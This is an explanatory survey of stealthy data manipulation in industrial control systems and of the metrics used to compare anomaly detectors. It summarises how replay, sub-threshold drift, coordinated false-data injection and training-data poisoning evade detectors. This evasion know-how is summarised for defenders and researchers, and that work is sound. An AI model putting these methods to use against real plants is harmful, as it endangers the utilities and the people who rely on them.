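# Stealthy data manipulation in cyber-physical systems and how anomaly detectors are compared

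## What does an anomaly detector in a physical plant watch, and when is an attack stealthy?

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that computers run through sensors and actuators, such as a power grid, water works, factory or modern car. The computers act on sensor readings, so anyone who can change the readings can change what the plant does or hide what has already happened in it. One defence is an anomaly detector, a program that learns what normal readings look like and raises an alarm when new readings depart from them. Researchers have built many of these detectors over the past decade or so. Some manipulated readings still get past them, and the number reported depends partly on how researchers count.

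### A water tank and its computers

In a simple example, a level sensor measures the height of the water in a tank, a pump fills the tank and a valve empties it. The pump and valve are actuators, the devices that carry out commands. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, reads the level about once a second and is programmed to turn the pump on when the water falls to two metres and off when it reaches four. A supervisory computer, usually called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), gathers readings from many controllers, stores them and shows them to the staff on a screen.

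A level reading therefore passes from the sensor to the controller, then to the supervisory computer, and then to the screen. An attacker can alter it at any of these steps, and the effect depends on which one. If the controller receives a reading of three metres when the water is at four, the pump keeps running and the tank overflows, even though the controller's program is working as its engineers wrote it. If the controller receives the true level and only the supervisory computer receives a false one, the tank stays safe but the staff are misled. An attacker can also leave the readings alone and send the pump a false command, in which case the sensor correctly reports the rising water.

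A detector can check only the data that reaches its location. *Departure-Based Intrusion Detection* (Aoudi, 2019) places the detector on the network that connects sensors, actuators and controllers. *EPASAD* (Maurya, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) places it on the supervisory system, one step further along the data path. If someone falsified a value between these two locations, only the second detector would receive the false value.

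An anomaly detector watches the physical readings because firewalls and network monitors can miss an attack when they inspect the traffic. Aoudi explains that a data packet can look ordinary to a network monitor, which doesn't check the values inside, and still carry a number that drives the process into an unsafe state.

### Learn, score, compare

Nearly all the detectors in this literature work in the same three steps. They learn from a recording of normal operation. They then give each new reading, or each short run of readings, an anomaly score, a number that grows as the data look less normal. Finally they compare the score with a threshold and raise an alarm when the score is higher. If *s* is the score at time *t* and θ the threshold, the whole decision is

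*s*(*t*) > θ → alarm.

The oldest kind of score is the residual, the difference between the sensor's reading and the value predicted by a model of normal operation. Suppose the tank has a floor of ten square metres and the pump adds a net 0.6 cubic metres of water a minute. The water should rise six centimetres a minute, so a minute after a reading of 3.00 metres, the model predicts 3.06. If the sensor reads 3.07, the residual is one centimetre. Ripples normally move the reading by up to two centimetres, so the engineers set the threshold at three. The detector therefore accepts a reading of 3.07 metres but would raise an alarm at 3.20.

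The model is simple for one tank but may take months of expert work for a whole plant. Aoudi also objects that predicting what the plant will do next is harder than noticing that it has changed, and that noise spoils the predictions. That argument led to PASAD (Process-Aware Stealthy Attack Detection), which Aoudi, Iturbe and Almgren presented in *Truth Will Out* (2018). PASAD measures how far a sensor's recent pattern has moved from its normal pattern, without forecasting anything. This distance, called the "departure score", replaces the residual. The other steps are the same, and they also apply to other machines. *CASAD* (2019), a paper on the networks inside vehicles, describes PASAD as an offline learning phase followed by an online phase of scoring and comparison.

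PASAD sets its threshold to the largest score that occurred in normal operation. *IPAL* (2021), a project to run industrial intrusion detectors on a common data format, reproduced a chemical-plant example from the original software. The threshold there was about 0.065, and the score crossed it after about 3.6 hours. This rule guarantees no alarms on the data used to set the threshold, but a single odd, harmless moment in that data raises the threshold for all later data.

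Detectors are usually trained without any attack data. In *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a review of work from 2013 to 2023, Moriano, Hespeler and colleagues (2024) distinguish supervised methods, which train on labelled examples of both normal and anomalous data, from semi-supervised methods, which train on normal data alone. Supervised methods have few attacks to train on because attacks on plants are rare. Each attack is also designed by people who have studied one particular installation, often with old and proprietary equipment, so training on an attack on a steel mill does little to help a detector recognise an attack on a reservoir. Normal data are plentiful and repetitive. Aoudi points out that anomaly detection has a poor reputation in office networks because people behave irregularly and set off false alarms, whereas machines communicating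 with each other do much the same thing all day.

A detector trained on past normal operation flags anything unusual, whether or not an attack caused it. A new pump or a dry summer can therefore trigger a false alarm. Moriano and colleagues treat this problem as concept drift, meaning that the pattern a detector learned no longer holds. The training data must also be free of attacks, because a detector trained on an attack learns to accept it. Maurya and colleagues state this requirement for their own data, though they allow noise.

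### What "stealthy" means

False data injection means changing sensor or command values on their way to the computer that uses them. The false values may be invented, or they may be real readings from an earlier time. In a replay attack, the intruder records readings during a quiet period and feeds them back later, while something else is going on in the plant. Li, in *Passive Methods for Detection of Subtle Process Variations*, treats replay as about the simplest form of false data injection, and one that can get round conventional detectors. The replayed readings can pass because they match the normal behaviour the detector has learned to accept. They still disagree with any measurements the attacker did not replay, such as a pump's electricity consumption or the reading from its outlet meter.

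An attack is stealthy when it keeps a given detector's alarms at or near their normal rate, so a claim that an attack is stealthy is incomplete unless it specifies the detector and its threshold. In the tank, a reading that is two centimetres off raises no alarm if the threshold is three centimetres. If the threshold is one centimetre, the reading raises an alarm, but so do ripples. A different detector, which adds up the pump's flow over a day and compares the total with the level, might catch the error whatever the first detector's threshold was.

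Papers on PASAD use "stealthy" somewhat differently from the rest of the literature. They classify attacks by how strongly the attacker disturbs the process. Maurya and colleagues distinguish three classes. They tested PASAD and EPASAD, their own variant that draws a tighter boundary around the normal data, on all three in a simulated chemical plant. Recall here is the share of attacked readings that raised an alarm, averaged over the plant's sensors.

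| Class | What the attacker does | Recall, PASAD | Recall, EPASAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct damage | Makes no effort to hide; tries to damage equipment or stop the process before anyone reacts | 46.2% | 51.0% |
| Stealthy | Keeps the disturbance within the noise of the readings, so that harm builds up slowly | 50.3% | 54.2% |
| Micro-stealthy | Disturbs the process less still; the plant keeps running but wastes material and money | 7.5% | 17.3% |

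In this 2022 test, PASAD caught about half of the readings under "stealthy" attack with no false alarms, so those attacks were not stealthy against PASAD in the stricter sense. Aoudi and colleagues designed it to detect attackers who try to stay within the noise. Only the micro-stealthy attacks come close to being stealthy in the stricter sense, and EPASAD detects them slightly better than PASAD does.

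The boundaries between the classes are also imprecise, since one of the micro-stealthy attacks and one of the stealthy ones are the same manipulation at different strengths. Both detectors did slightly worse on direct damage than on the stealthy attacks, even though Maurya and colleagues call direct damage trivial to detect. One reason they give for the low recall across all classes is that the labels change to "attack" as soon as the intruder acts, while the physical process takes time to respond. The averaging probably lowers recall too, because an attack can wreck one part of a plant while barely affecting most of its sensors, and each unaffected sensor pulls the average down. Low recall on this measure therefore doesn't mean that half of the attacks went undetected.

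### What a threat model has to state

Stealth depends as much on the attacker as on the detector. A paper's threat model should therefore state what the attacker knows and which channels the attacker can write to, such as one sensor, every sensor, the commands to the actuators, or the supervisory computer's records. To replay old readings, the attacker only needs to have recorded them. Inventing readings that obey the plant's physics requires some model of the plant, and deliberately staying below a threshold also requires some knowledge of the detector. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020), a study of how well anomaly detectors resist manipulation, describes the attackers that earlier papers assumed. For PASAD, the attacker can manipulate process data and has models of the system to do it with. Another definition the study quotes also gives the attacker control of the actuators.

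A threat model should also state whether the attack changes the process itself, the detector's view of it, or both, which is the detail papers most easily leave vague. The seven chemical-plant attacks in the table all disturb the process. In some, the attacker alters what an actuator does, and the sensors correctly report the consequences. In others, the attacker falsifies one sensor's readings, and the controller causes the harm by responding to them. In none does the attacker forge the remaining readings to hide the effects. These attacks are stealthy because the disturbances are small, whereas a replay attack substitutes earlier readings for the current ones and can therefore hide a disturbance of any size. A good score against small disturbances is thus weak evidence that a detector would catch a replay, even though both are often called stealthy attacks.

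### The plants that researchers test on

Studies often use six test systems. SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a small working treatment plant at a university in Singapore, and its dataset covers seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks. Its companion, WADI (Water Distribution), is a network of tanks and pipes that models a town's supply, with fourteen normal days and two with attacks. HAI, from South Korea, connects a boiler, a turbine and a water-treatment rig through a simulator of electricity generation. The Tennessee Eastman process is a computer simulation of a chemical plant from 1993. The study behind the table above used 41 sensor series from it, each 48 hours long, with the last eight hours under attack. C-Town is a simulated water network with 43 variables and one reading an hour. The IEEE test cases are standard descriptions of electricity grids with 14 to several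 hundred connection points. Researchers use them to calculate power flows and then falsify some of the measurements.

C-Town tests detectors over a longer period than the chemical plant does, with 14 attacks spread over nine months and long normal stretches between them. Maurya and colleagues report that EPASAD detected all 14 with a false-alarm rate of 3.7%, and that its recall was 64.3%, compared with 54.8% for PASAD. EPASAD could detect every attack while missing more than a third of the attacked readings because one alarm is enough to count an attack as detected.

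The researchers staged the attacks themselves in all six systems, which is normal for the field. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 83 collections of data from or about industrial control systems and found that only 15.7% came from real operations. It also found practically no evidence from the level of the field devices. Studies in live plants tend to address other questions. Aoudi and colleagues, for example, ran a PASAD prototype in a paper factory for 75 days to learn whether such a detector can cope with real networks and modest hardware.

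### What has happened outside the laboratory

Evidence from real incidents is thinner and of a different kind. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that interfered with uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Ralph Langner, a control-systems engineer who analyzed its code, found that one part of it recorded a short stretch of normal sensor values and played them back in a loop during the sabotage. This was a full replay attack, since it altered the process and falsified the view of it at the same time. Other often-cited incidents include the 2014 attack on a German steel mill and the 2015 Ukrainian power cut, which Maurya and colleagues say affected about 225,000 customers. These show that intruders can reach industrial systems and do harm, but they are poor evidence about falsified readings.

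The FBI and six other US agencies issued the advisory *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) in April and updated it on July 22. It reports that intruders manipulated the data on operators' displays and changed or deleted controller logic at organisations in government services, water and energy. Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so systems could enter unsafe conditions without alerting staff. At one site, the intruders kept the program that ran the equipment and added logic that overrode the instructions for safe operating limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a warning that operators see normal displays and receive no alerts during such attacks.

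This is concealment from people and built-in alarms. A learned detector might have caught the attack, depending on where it was installed. The advisory does not describe an intruder shaping readings to stay below such a detector's threshold; evidence of that comes from testbeds and simulations.

In a case from May 2026, intruders falsified readings without altering the physical process. Lyngaas reported for CNN, in *Hackers have breached tank readers at US gas stations*, that they had reached fuel gauges that were online without passwords and had in some cases changed the displayed readings. Unnamed sources said US officials suspected Iran. According to Gulf News' *Cyber probe focuses on exposed gas station tank gauges amid Iran-linked suspicions*, which draws on the same report, the fuel in the tanks did not change and nobody was harmed, but officials feared that the same access could be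 used to hide a leak.

Most of the attacks the public heard about that summer were much easier to notice. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems that attackers had targeted in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States* describes changed passwords, lost pressure, some flooding and a return to manual control, with no evidence that the drinking water had become unsafe. It mentions no falsified readings. Staff who are locked out of their own controllers can tell that something is wrong without an anomaly detector.

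## What do accuracy, precision, recall and F1 say about a detector?

Researchers test a detector by running it on a recording in which every reading is labeled normal or attacked, then comparing its alarms with the labels. Almost every score in this literature comes from counting the agreements and disagreements, but the usual scores can give very different impressions of the same detector. In *SoK*, Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023) surveyed 609 papers on industrial intrusion detection and concluded that the field's most common measures are ambiguous and give an incomplete picture without context.

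### The confusion matrix

Take a recording of 100,000 readings, 1,000 of them under attack. At one reading a second it covers nearly 28 hours, and the attack lasts about 17 minutes. A detector raises an alarm on 1,000 readings. Of these, 600 are attacked readings (true positives, TP) and 400 are normal ones (false positives, FP, or false alarms). The detector therefore misses 400 attacked readings (false negatives, FN) and correctly stays silent on 98,600 normal ones (true negatives, TN). A confusion matrix is a table of these four counts:

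| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked reading | 600 (TP) | 400 (FN) |
| Normal reading | 400 (FP) | 98,600 (TN) |

The standard measures are ratios of the counts:

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, the share of all readings the detector got right | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 99,200 / 100,000 = 99.2% |
| Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks | TP / (TP + FP) | 600 / 1,000 = 0.60 |
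| Recall, the share of attacked readings that raise an alarm | TP / (TP + FN) | 600 / 1,000 = 0.60 |
| False-positive rate, the share of normal readings that raise an alarm | FP / (FP + TN) | 400 / 99,000 = 0.4% |
| F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 1,200 / 2,000 = 0.60 |

Precision and the false-positive rate both get worse as false alarms increase, but precision is the share of alarms that are correct, while the false-positive rate is the share of normal readings that trigger an alarm. If a detector checks 100,000 normal readings and 400 of its 1,000 alarms are false, its false-positive rate is 0.4% and its precision is 60%. A paper that reports only the false-positive rate can make a detector seem far more trustworthy than its operators would find it.

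The formula for F1 follows from the definition of a harmonic mean, which averages reciprocals:

1/F1 = ½ (1/precision + 1/recall) = ½ [(TP + FP)/TP + (TP + FN)/TP] = (2TP + FP + FN) / 2TP.

F1 is a harmonic mean, so it stays close to the smaller of precision and recall. This is useful because a system can always reach 100% recall by giving up precision (*Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, 2022). A detector that raises an alarm on every reading does this here, with a precision of 0.01. The ordinary average of its precision and recall would be 0.505, but its F1 is 0.02.

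### Accuracy when attacks are rare

A detector that never raises an alarm gets all 99,000 normal readings right. Its accuracy is 99.0%, only 0.2 percentage points below that of the detector that caught 600 attacked readings.

If the attack becomes stealthier and the working detector catches only 100 of the 1,000 attacked readings, it still raises the same 400 false alarms, because those come from normal readings that the attacker didn't change.

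| Case | Caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarms at all | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Original attack | 600 | 400 | 99.2% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Stealthier attack | 100 | 400 | 98.7% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The detector has lost five-sixths of its detections, but its accuracy has fallen by only half a percentage point, to just below that of a detector that never raises an alarm. Relative to that baseline, each true positive adds one correct answer and each false positive removes one, so a detector has higher accuracy than the baseline only when more than half of its alarms are real. Plant operators might still accept four false alarms for each real one if the real one prevented an overflow.

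Even the stealthier attack isn't stealthy in the strict sense, because the detector flags 10% of the attacked readings and only 0.4% of the normal ones. If the attacker reduced alarms to the normal rate, about four of the 1,000 attacked readings would trigger an alarm, and accuracy would be 98.6%. Accuracy therefore differs by only 0.6 percentage points between a moderately useful detector and one that cannot tell attacks from normal operation.

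Attacks are more common in the public test recordings than in this example, but accuracy is still misleading. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, put the share of attack data at 12.14% in SWaT and 5.77% in WADI. A detector that never raised an alarm would therefore have an accuracy of 87.9% on SWaT and 94.2% on WADI. The 2022 survey found studies that reported only accuracy, and Kampourakis and colleagues found in 2026 that accuracy was still in use despite the imbalance.

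Accuracy is more informative when the test contains about as many attacks as normal cases. In *An Adaptive Cyber-Resilient Framework for P2P Energy Trading under Optimal Stealthy Attacks*, Devangi, Bansal and Singhal (2026) tested a detector on a simulated market in which eight small electricity grids trade with one another. Their test set had 10,500 normal and 10,500 attacked scenarios. The detector caught 10,284 attacks, missed 216 and raised 101 false alarms, for an accuracy of 98.5% and a precision of 99.0%. The detector and its four competitors rank in the same order by accuracy as by F1.

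Suppose the detector kept the same recall and false-positive rate on 100,000 scenarios, of which 1,000 were attacks. It would catch about 979 attacks and raise about 952 false alarms. Precision would fall from 99% to 51%, while accuracy would rise slightly, to 99.0%. The balanced test is good evidence that the detector can separate the two kinds of scenario, but its precision figure does not apply to a market where attacks are rare.

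### What F1 leaves out

The formula for F1 leaves out true negatives, so a large number of normal readings does not inflate the score as it does accuracy. But this also means that F1 does not measure the rate of false alarms among normal readings. If the recording continued for another 100,000 normal readings without a false alarm, F1 would stay at 0.60, although false alarms would be half as frequent.

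Despite this omission, F1 still depends on how rare attacks are. For a detector that raises an alarm on everything, precision equals the attacked share *p* and recall is 1, so F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). That gives 0.02 in the running example, 0.11 on WADI and 0.22 on SWaT. The detector's F1 of 0.13 against the stealthier attack is well above this baseline in the example but would be well below it on SWaT. Anyone comparing F1 scores from two recordings needs to know the attacked share in each.

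F1 also gives missed attacks and false alarms equal weight, so detectors that make very different errors can have the same score. Consider two more detectors on the same 100,000 readings, taken over 28 hours. The first catches 450 of the 1,000 attacked readings and raises 50 false alarms, so its precision is 0.90 and its recall is 0.45. The second catches 900 and raises 1,100 false alarms, so its precision is 0.45 and its recall is 0.90. Both have an F1 of exactly 0.60.

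Which detector is better depends on how much harm each type of error does. The eager detector misses 450 fewer attacked readings but raises 1,050 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. Researchers can build such a preference into the score by using F2, which gives recall more weight than F1 does, or F0.5, which gives precision more weight. F2 is 0.50 for the cautious detector and 0.75 for the eager one, while F0.5 is 0.75 for the cautious detector and 0.50 for the eager one. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the correlation between alarms and labels and, unlike the F-scores, takes true negatives into account, is 0.63 for both, so it doesn't favour either detector.

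F1 also doesn't depend on when the alarms come. Suppose one detector catches the first 600 seconds of the 1,000-second attack and another catches the last 600, with 400 false alarms each. Their scores are identical, but the second gives no warning for the first six minutes and 40 seconds. In the water tank described earlier, where the pump raises the level by six centimetres a minute, the water could rise 40 centimetres in that time. Point adjustment, which counts a whole attack as caught after a single alarm, would give both detectors perfect recall, so the delay wouldn't show up there either. Kampourakis and colleagues recommend reporting the detection delay, the number of false alarms per unit of time and the number of alarms per attack alongside F1, and find that studies rarely report them.

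### Scores over all thresholds

Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 are each calculated at a single threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacked readings but also raises more false alarms, so the same detector can have different F1 scores in two papers just because their thresholds differ. Curves avoid this by showing the results at every threshold, but the threshold must still be chosen separately.

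To draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, start with a threshold so high that nothing raises an alarm and lower it step by step. At each step, plot recall on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal one. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where there are no alarms, to the top right, where every reading raises one. A detector that scores readings at random follows the diagonal, with an area of 0.5 beneath it, and a perfect detector has an area of 1. The area also has a direct meaning. If *s* is the anomaly score, it equals

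P(*s*(attacked) > *s*(normal)) + ½ P(*s*(attacked) = *s*(normal)),

the probability that a randomly chosen attacked reading scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half.

A precision-recall curve comes from the same sweep but plots precision against recall. Researchers often summarise it by average precision, the sum of the precision at each threshold weighted by the increase in recall at that step. Random scoring gives an average precision equal to the attacked share, so the baseline is 0.01 in the running example and 0.5 in a balanced test.

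Because of that moving baseline, the two curves can give different impressions of a detector when attacks are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated a classifier on 1,000 positive cases, first with 1,000 negatives and then with 10,000. At one threshold, it caught 500 positives and flagged 16% of the negatives in both tests, so its point on the ROC curve did not move. But false alarms rose from 160 to 1,600, and precision dropped from about 75% to about 25%. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) adds that the imbalance in a test set often differs from the imbalance in actual use, and recommends calculating precision-recall curves for several plausible ratios.

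Hermary and colleagues compared the measures across possible combinations of detection and false-alarm rates. The measures largely agreed when attacks made up about 10% to 28% of the data, a range that includes SWaT's share. At WADI's share and below, they diverged, and the area under the ROC curve and F1 agreed least.

Real detectors show the same disagreement. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used one formula to convert the residuals of five detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI into anomaly scores. On HAI, the largest ROC area was 0.91, for TranAD, a neural network that tries to reconstruct normal readings. FuSAGNet, which also learns how the sensors relate to one another, had a ROC area of 0.90 but a higher average precision, 0.65 against TranAD's 0.59. Part of that gap may come from data preparation, since the share of attack data in the detectors' outputs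 varied between 2.2% and 3.6%.

The reversal on WADI was larger. GeCo, which derives a model of the process from normal operation, had a ROC area of 0.62 but an average precision of 0.08, close to random scoring. GDN, which predicts each sensor from related ones, had a ROC area of 0.53, barely better than random, but an average precision of 0.20. GDN probably gave a few attacked readings very high scores and ranked many other attacked readings below normal ones. It would be a poor general detector, but its few strongest alarms would be worth investigating.

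### Choosing between the two areas

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that rare events do not, as a general rule, justify using the area under the precision-recall curve, although researchers commonly claim that they do. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim, 167 of them without any citation. Of the other 257, 135 cited no paper that makes it. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) repeats the claim.

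Their mathematical argument compares how the two areas penalise false alarms. Let *t* be the score of a randomly chosen attacked reading, FPR(*t*) the false-positive rate with the threshold at *t*, *A*(*t*) the share of all readings that score above *t*, and *p* the attacked share. Then, averaging over the attacked readings,

ROC area = 1 − mean of FPR(*t*),

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − *p*) × mean of FPR(*t*)/*A*(*t*).

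*A*(*t*) is small near the top of the ranking, so dividing by it makes false alarms there count for much more. In the running example, suppose a normal reading has the highest score and an attacked one the second highest. Swapping them raises average precision by 0.0005. Swapping a similar pair around rank 10,000, with 900 attacked readings above it, raises average precision by about nine billionths. Either swap raises the ROC area by ten billionths.

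The choice therefore depends on which errors matter, not just on how rare attacks are. McDermott and colleagues recommend the ROC area when misses do more harm than false alarms or when the harm from each is not yet known, and the precision-recall area when false alarms do more harm. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) makes the same distinction and lists intrusion detection as a case where false alarms are harmful. Physical plants are harder to classify because a missed attack can wreck equipment. Saito and Rehmsmeier's simulation is still a good reason to look at precision, the share of alarms that are real, but it does not establish that the detector with the larger precision-recall area is always better.

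Much of the ROC curve is irrelevant to a plant. *Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) notes that even a false-positive rate of 0.1 may be too high in severely imbalanced problems, and measures the area under the curve only over a narrow range of low rates. In the running example, a rate of 0.1 would mean 9,900 false alarms against at most 1,000 real ones. Shi and colleagues report recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, which they determine afterwards from the labelled test data. By that measure, TranAD and FuSAGNet were almost level on HAI, at 72% and 71%.

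## Why can manipulated readings look normal to a learned detector?

A learned detector raises an alarm when readings break a regularity it learned from normal operation. It can miss any manipulation that leaves those regularities intact, regardless of what is happening to the plant. *No Need to Know Physics* sorts the regularities into agreement between sensors, agreement over time, and the statistics of each sensor.

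### Three kinds of agreement

Suppose the water tank has a pressure gauge in its floor as well as a level sensor. Water presses on the floor with about 9.8 kilopascals for every metre of depth, so the gauge should read about 29 kilopascals when the level is three metres. A reading of 20 kilopascals at that level breaks the agreement between sensors (spatial consistency), although either value alone would be ordinary. A jump from 2.5 to 3.5 metres in one second breaks the agreement over time (temporal consistency), although the tank is often at either level. Statistical properties include the average, spread and noise of a sensor's readings. Each instrument has slightly different noise, which some detectors use as a fingerprint.

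All three follow from the standard description of a linear system:

*x*(*t*+1) = *A x*(*t*) + *B u*(*t*)

*y*(*t*) = *C x*(*t*) + *D u*(*t*)

Here *x* is the state of the plant, such as the water level, *u* the commands to the actuators and *y* the sensor readings. *C* and *D* determine how simultaneous readings relate to one another, while *A* and *B* determine how the state changes from one step to the next. All four affect the statistics of the readings. A learned detector can learn the effects of these matrices only from recorded data, and it may miss some of them.

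Of the nine published detectors that *No Need to Know Physics* classifies, seven compare sensors with one another, all nine check agreement over time at least partly, and only two fully check the readings' statistics. PASAD treats each sensor separately, so the level and pressure readings could contradict each other without affecting either sensor's score.

The researchers then tested four of the nine. They took recordings of attacks, replaced the attacked readings with false ones and measured recall again. Some false readings were replays of normal operation, and others were made up in ways that required no model of the plant. The table gives the lowest recall that any of these produced.

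| Detector | Between sensors | Over time | Statistics | Original recall | Recall, replayed | Recall, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASAD | No | Yes | Partly | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Rules mined from normal data | Yes | Yes | Partly | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Forecast of one sensor from its own past | No | Yes | Partly | 0.28 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Support vector machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

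Three of the four detectors lost nearly all their recall, even to invented readings that a person would recognise as false. The support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between normal and abnormal data, lost none of its recall to the invented readings. Its input is every sensor's reading at two moments, 100 time steps apart. When the researchers retrained it on a single moment or a single sensor, at least one kind of invented reading reduced its recall to zero. A version trained only on normal data also resisted the invented readings, so the protection came from comparing readings across sensors and time rather than from training on attacks.

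This was a small simulation with three sensors. The rule-based detector also makes the results harder to interpret, because it checks agreement between sensors and over time and still failed. Replacing 4 of its 43 readings cut its recall to 0.01. A "yes" in the table means only that the detector uses that kind of agreement somewhere, so it may still leave many individual relations unchecked. The researchers had to rebuild this detector from its published description and couldn't reproduce its original results on SWaT or WADI, so its row is weaker evidence than the others.

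### Changes too small or too slow to cross the threshold

A detector can miss an attack even when its model of the plant is perfect, because every threshold must allow for noise. Suppose a false level reading drifts from the true level by one centimetre a minute. The residual averages one centimetre, well below the threshold of three centimetres, but after an hour the reading is wrong by 60 centimetres. The micro-stealthy attacks on the simulated chemical plant probably escaped PASAD for a similar reason.

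Access to a single sensor or actuator can be enough to evade the detector, but the attacker needs a good idea of how much deviation it tolerates. Some researchers assume that the attacker has full knowledge. According to *No Need to Know Physics*, Urbina and colleagues assumed in their 2016 work that the attacker knows the physical model, the statistical test and the threshold.

The remaining evidence is that the errors all point in the same direction. Ordinary ripples cancel out over time, whereas a drift of one centimetre a minute adds up to 20 centimetres in 20 minutes. A detector that keeps a running total of its residuals can detect this drift when a test on single readings can't. Urbina and colleagues found that tests that take past residuals into account did better. The running total also needs a threshold, so a slower drift can still go undetected, but its harm builds up more slowly.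 The pressure gauge would also reveal the drift, unless the attacker controlled the gauge too.

### False readings that fit the learned relations

The classic example of a larger manipulation that escapes comes from electricity grids. A control centre can't measure everything it needs to know, so its computers estimate the state of the grid from many meters. In a simplified linear model, the *m* meter readings *z* depend on *n* unknown state variables *x*:

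*z* = *Hx* + *e*,

where *H* describes the layout of the grid and *e* is the meters' error. The estimator finds the state *x̂* that best fits the readings and raises an alarm if too much disagreement is left over:

‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖ > τ.

There are usually more meters than unknowns, so a broken meter's reading tends to be inconsistent with the others and increase the residual. If the meter errors are independent, normally distributed and scaled to a variance of one, the squared residual follows a chi-squared distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom. Engineers can use that distribution to choose τ for the false-alarm rate they will accept.

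Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids*, found that some coordinated changes to several meters alter the estimated state of the grid but leave the residual exactly as it was. The residual measures only how far the readings disagree, and these false readings are as consistent with one another as the true ones were. Because the residual is the same with and without the attack, lowering the threshold τ doesn't help, and the test's recall is no better than its false-positive rate.

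In the journal version, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) simulated a grid with 300 connection points and 1,122 meters. In most cases, ten compromised meters were enough to put a specific error into one state variable. But they describe the attacker's requirements as strong. The attacker must know the current layout of the grid, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns. Companies normally keep this information only in guarded control centres, and many of the meters are in protected substations. The linear model is also inaccurate for large grids, and experienced operators might notice something wrong. However, Liu and colleagues cite a 2010 attack on the fuller, nonlinear model that required less knowledge than some of their own attacks.

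The false readings have to agree with each other, so a meter that the attacker can't alter can expose them if it measures something that would be different in the false state. An operator can also check the estimate against information from outside the estimator, for example by calling the crew at a substation.

Learned detectors have a similar weakness, though usually without such an exact proof. An autoencoder, for example, is a neural network that compresses normal readings and then reconstructs them. The detector's score is the reconstruction error, so false readings that the network reconstructs well look normal. Erba, Taormina and colleagues tested such a detector on WADI in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2020). The detector's recall fell from 0.68 to 0.12 when the attacker altered 4 of 82 sensors.

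That attacker knew the detector's exact model and thresholds. In another test, the attacker controlled only the sensors connected to one controller. Recall again fell to 0.12 when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, but only to 0.36 without it. Knowing the detector therefore accounted for part of the drop, but a less informed attacker still hid almost half of what the detector would have caught.

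Erba and colleagues also repeated five physical manipulations on the WADI testbed itself. The detector caught four of them when the attacker did not conceal them and none when the attacker hid them with false readings, though in this test the attacker could alter every reading.

These detectors date from the late 2010s, but in newer work a good score against random errors can still hide a blind spot. In *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (2026), a detector flagged 82.8% of random errors in one channel but was blind, to a first approximation, in 64.7% of the audited combinations of task and sensors.

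### Old readings played back

If an attacker replays every sensor's readings from the same period, the readings agree with one another and have the right statistics. They are also consistent over time, except where the recording begins and ends. The attacker needs the recording and the ability to overwrite the readings, but doesn't need to know how the detector works. In Erba and colleagues' tests, replaying every sensor's readings reduced recall from 0.60 to zero on the simulated C-Town network and from 0.68 to 0.07 on WADI.

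Replaying only some of the sensors can make an attack easier to detect, because the others still report the current state of the plant. On C-Town, partial replay raised more alarms than no concealment until the attacker controlled about 40 of the 43 variables.

The share of readings an attacker must control for replay to work evidently depends on the plant and on which sensors the attacker can reach. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay performs badly when the attacker controls less than 95% of the readings, but their own results on WADI don't support this as a general rule, because replaying as few as three sensors could reduce recall.

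A replay may also be detectable where it begins and ends, since the recorded level is unlikely to match the real one at those moments. A detector that checks agreement over time can still miss these joins, as the support vector machine, which compared readings 100 steps apart, missed both. A defender who keeps old data can also search it for a stretch identical to the present one, because real noise rarely repeats exactly for long.

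### Attacks in the training data

Plants change, so operators may retrain a detector regularly to keep it from treating every change as an attack. An attacker who can influence the new training data may be able to shift what the detector accepts as normal, even if the original training data was clean.

In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) poisoned a continually learning autoencoder on the Tennessee Eastman simulation. They tested four attacks that the clean detector caught. The poisoned detector raised no alerts for three of them and flagged the fourth only just before the plant shut down, too late to be useful.

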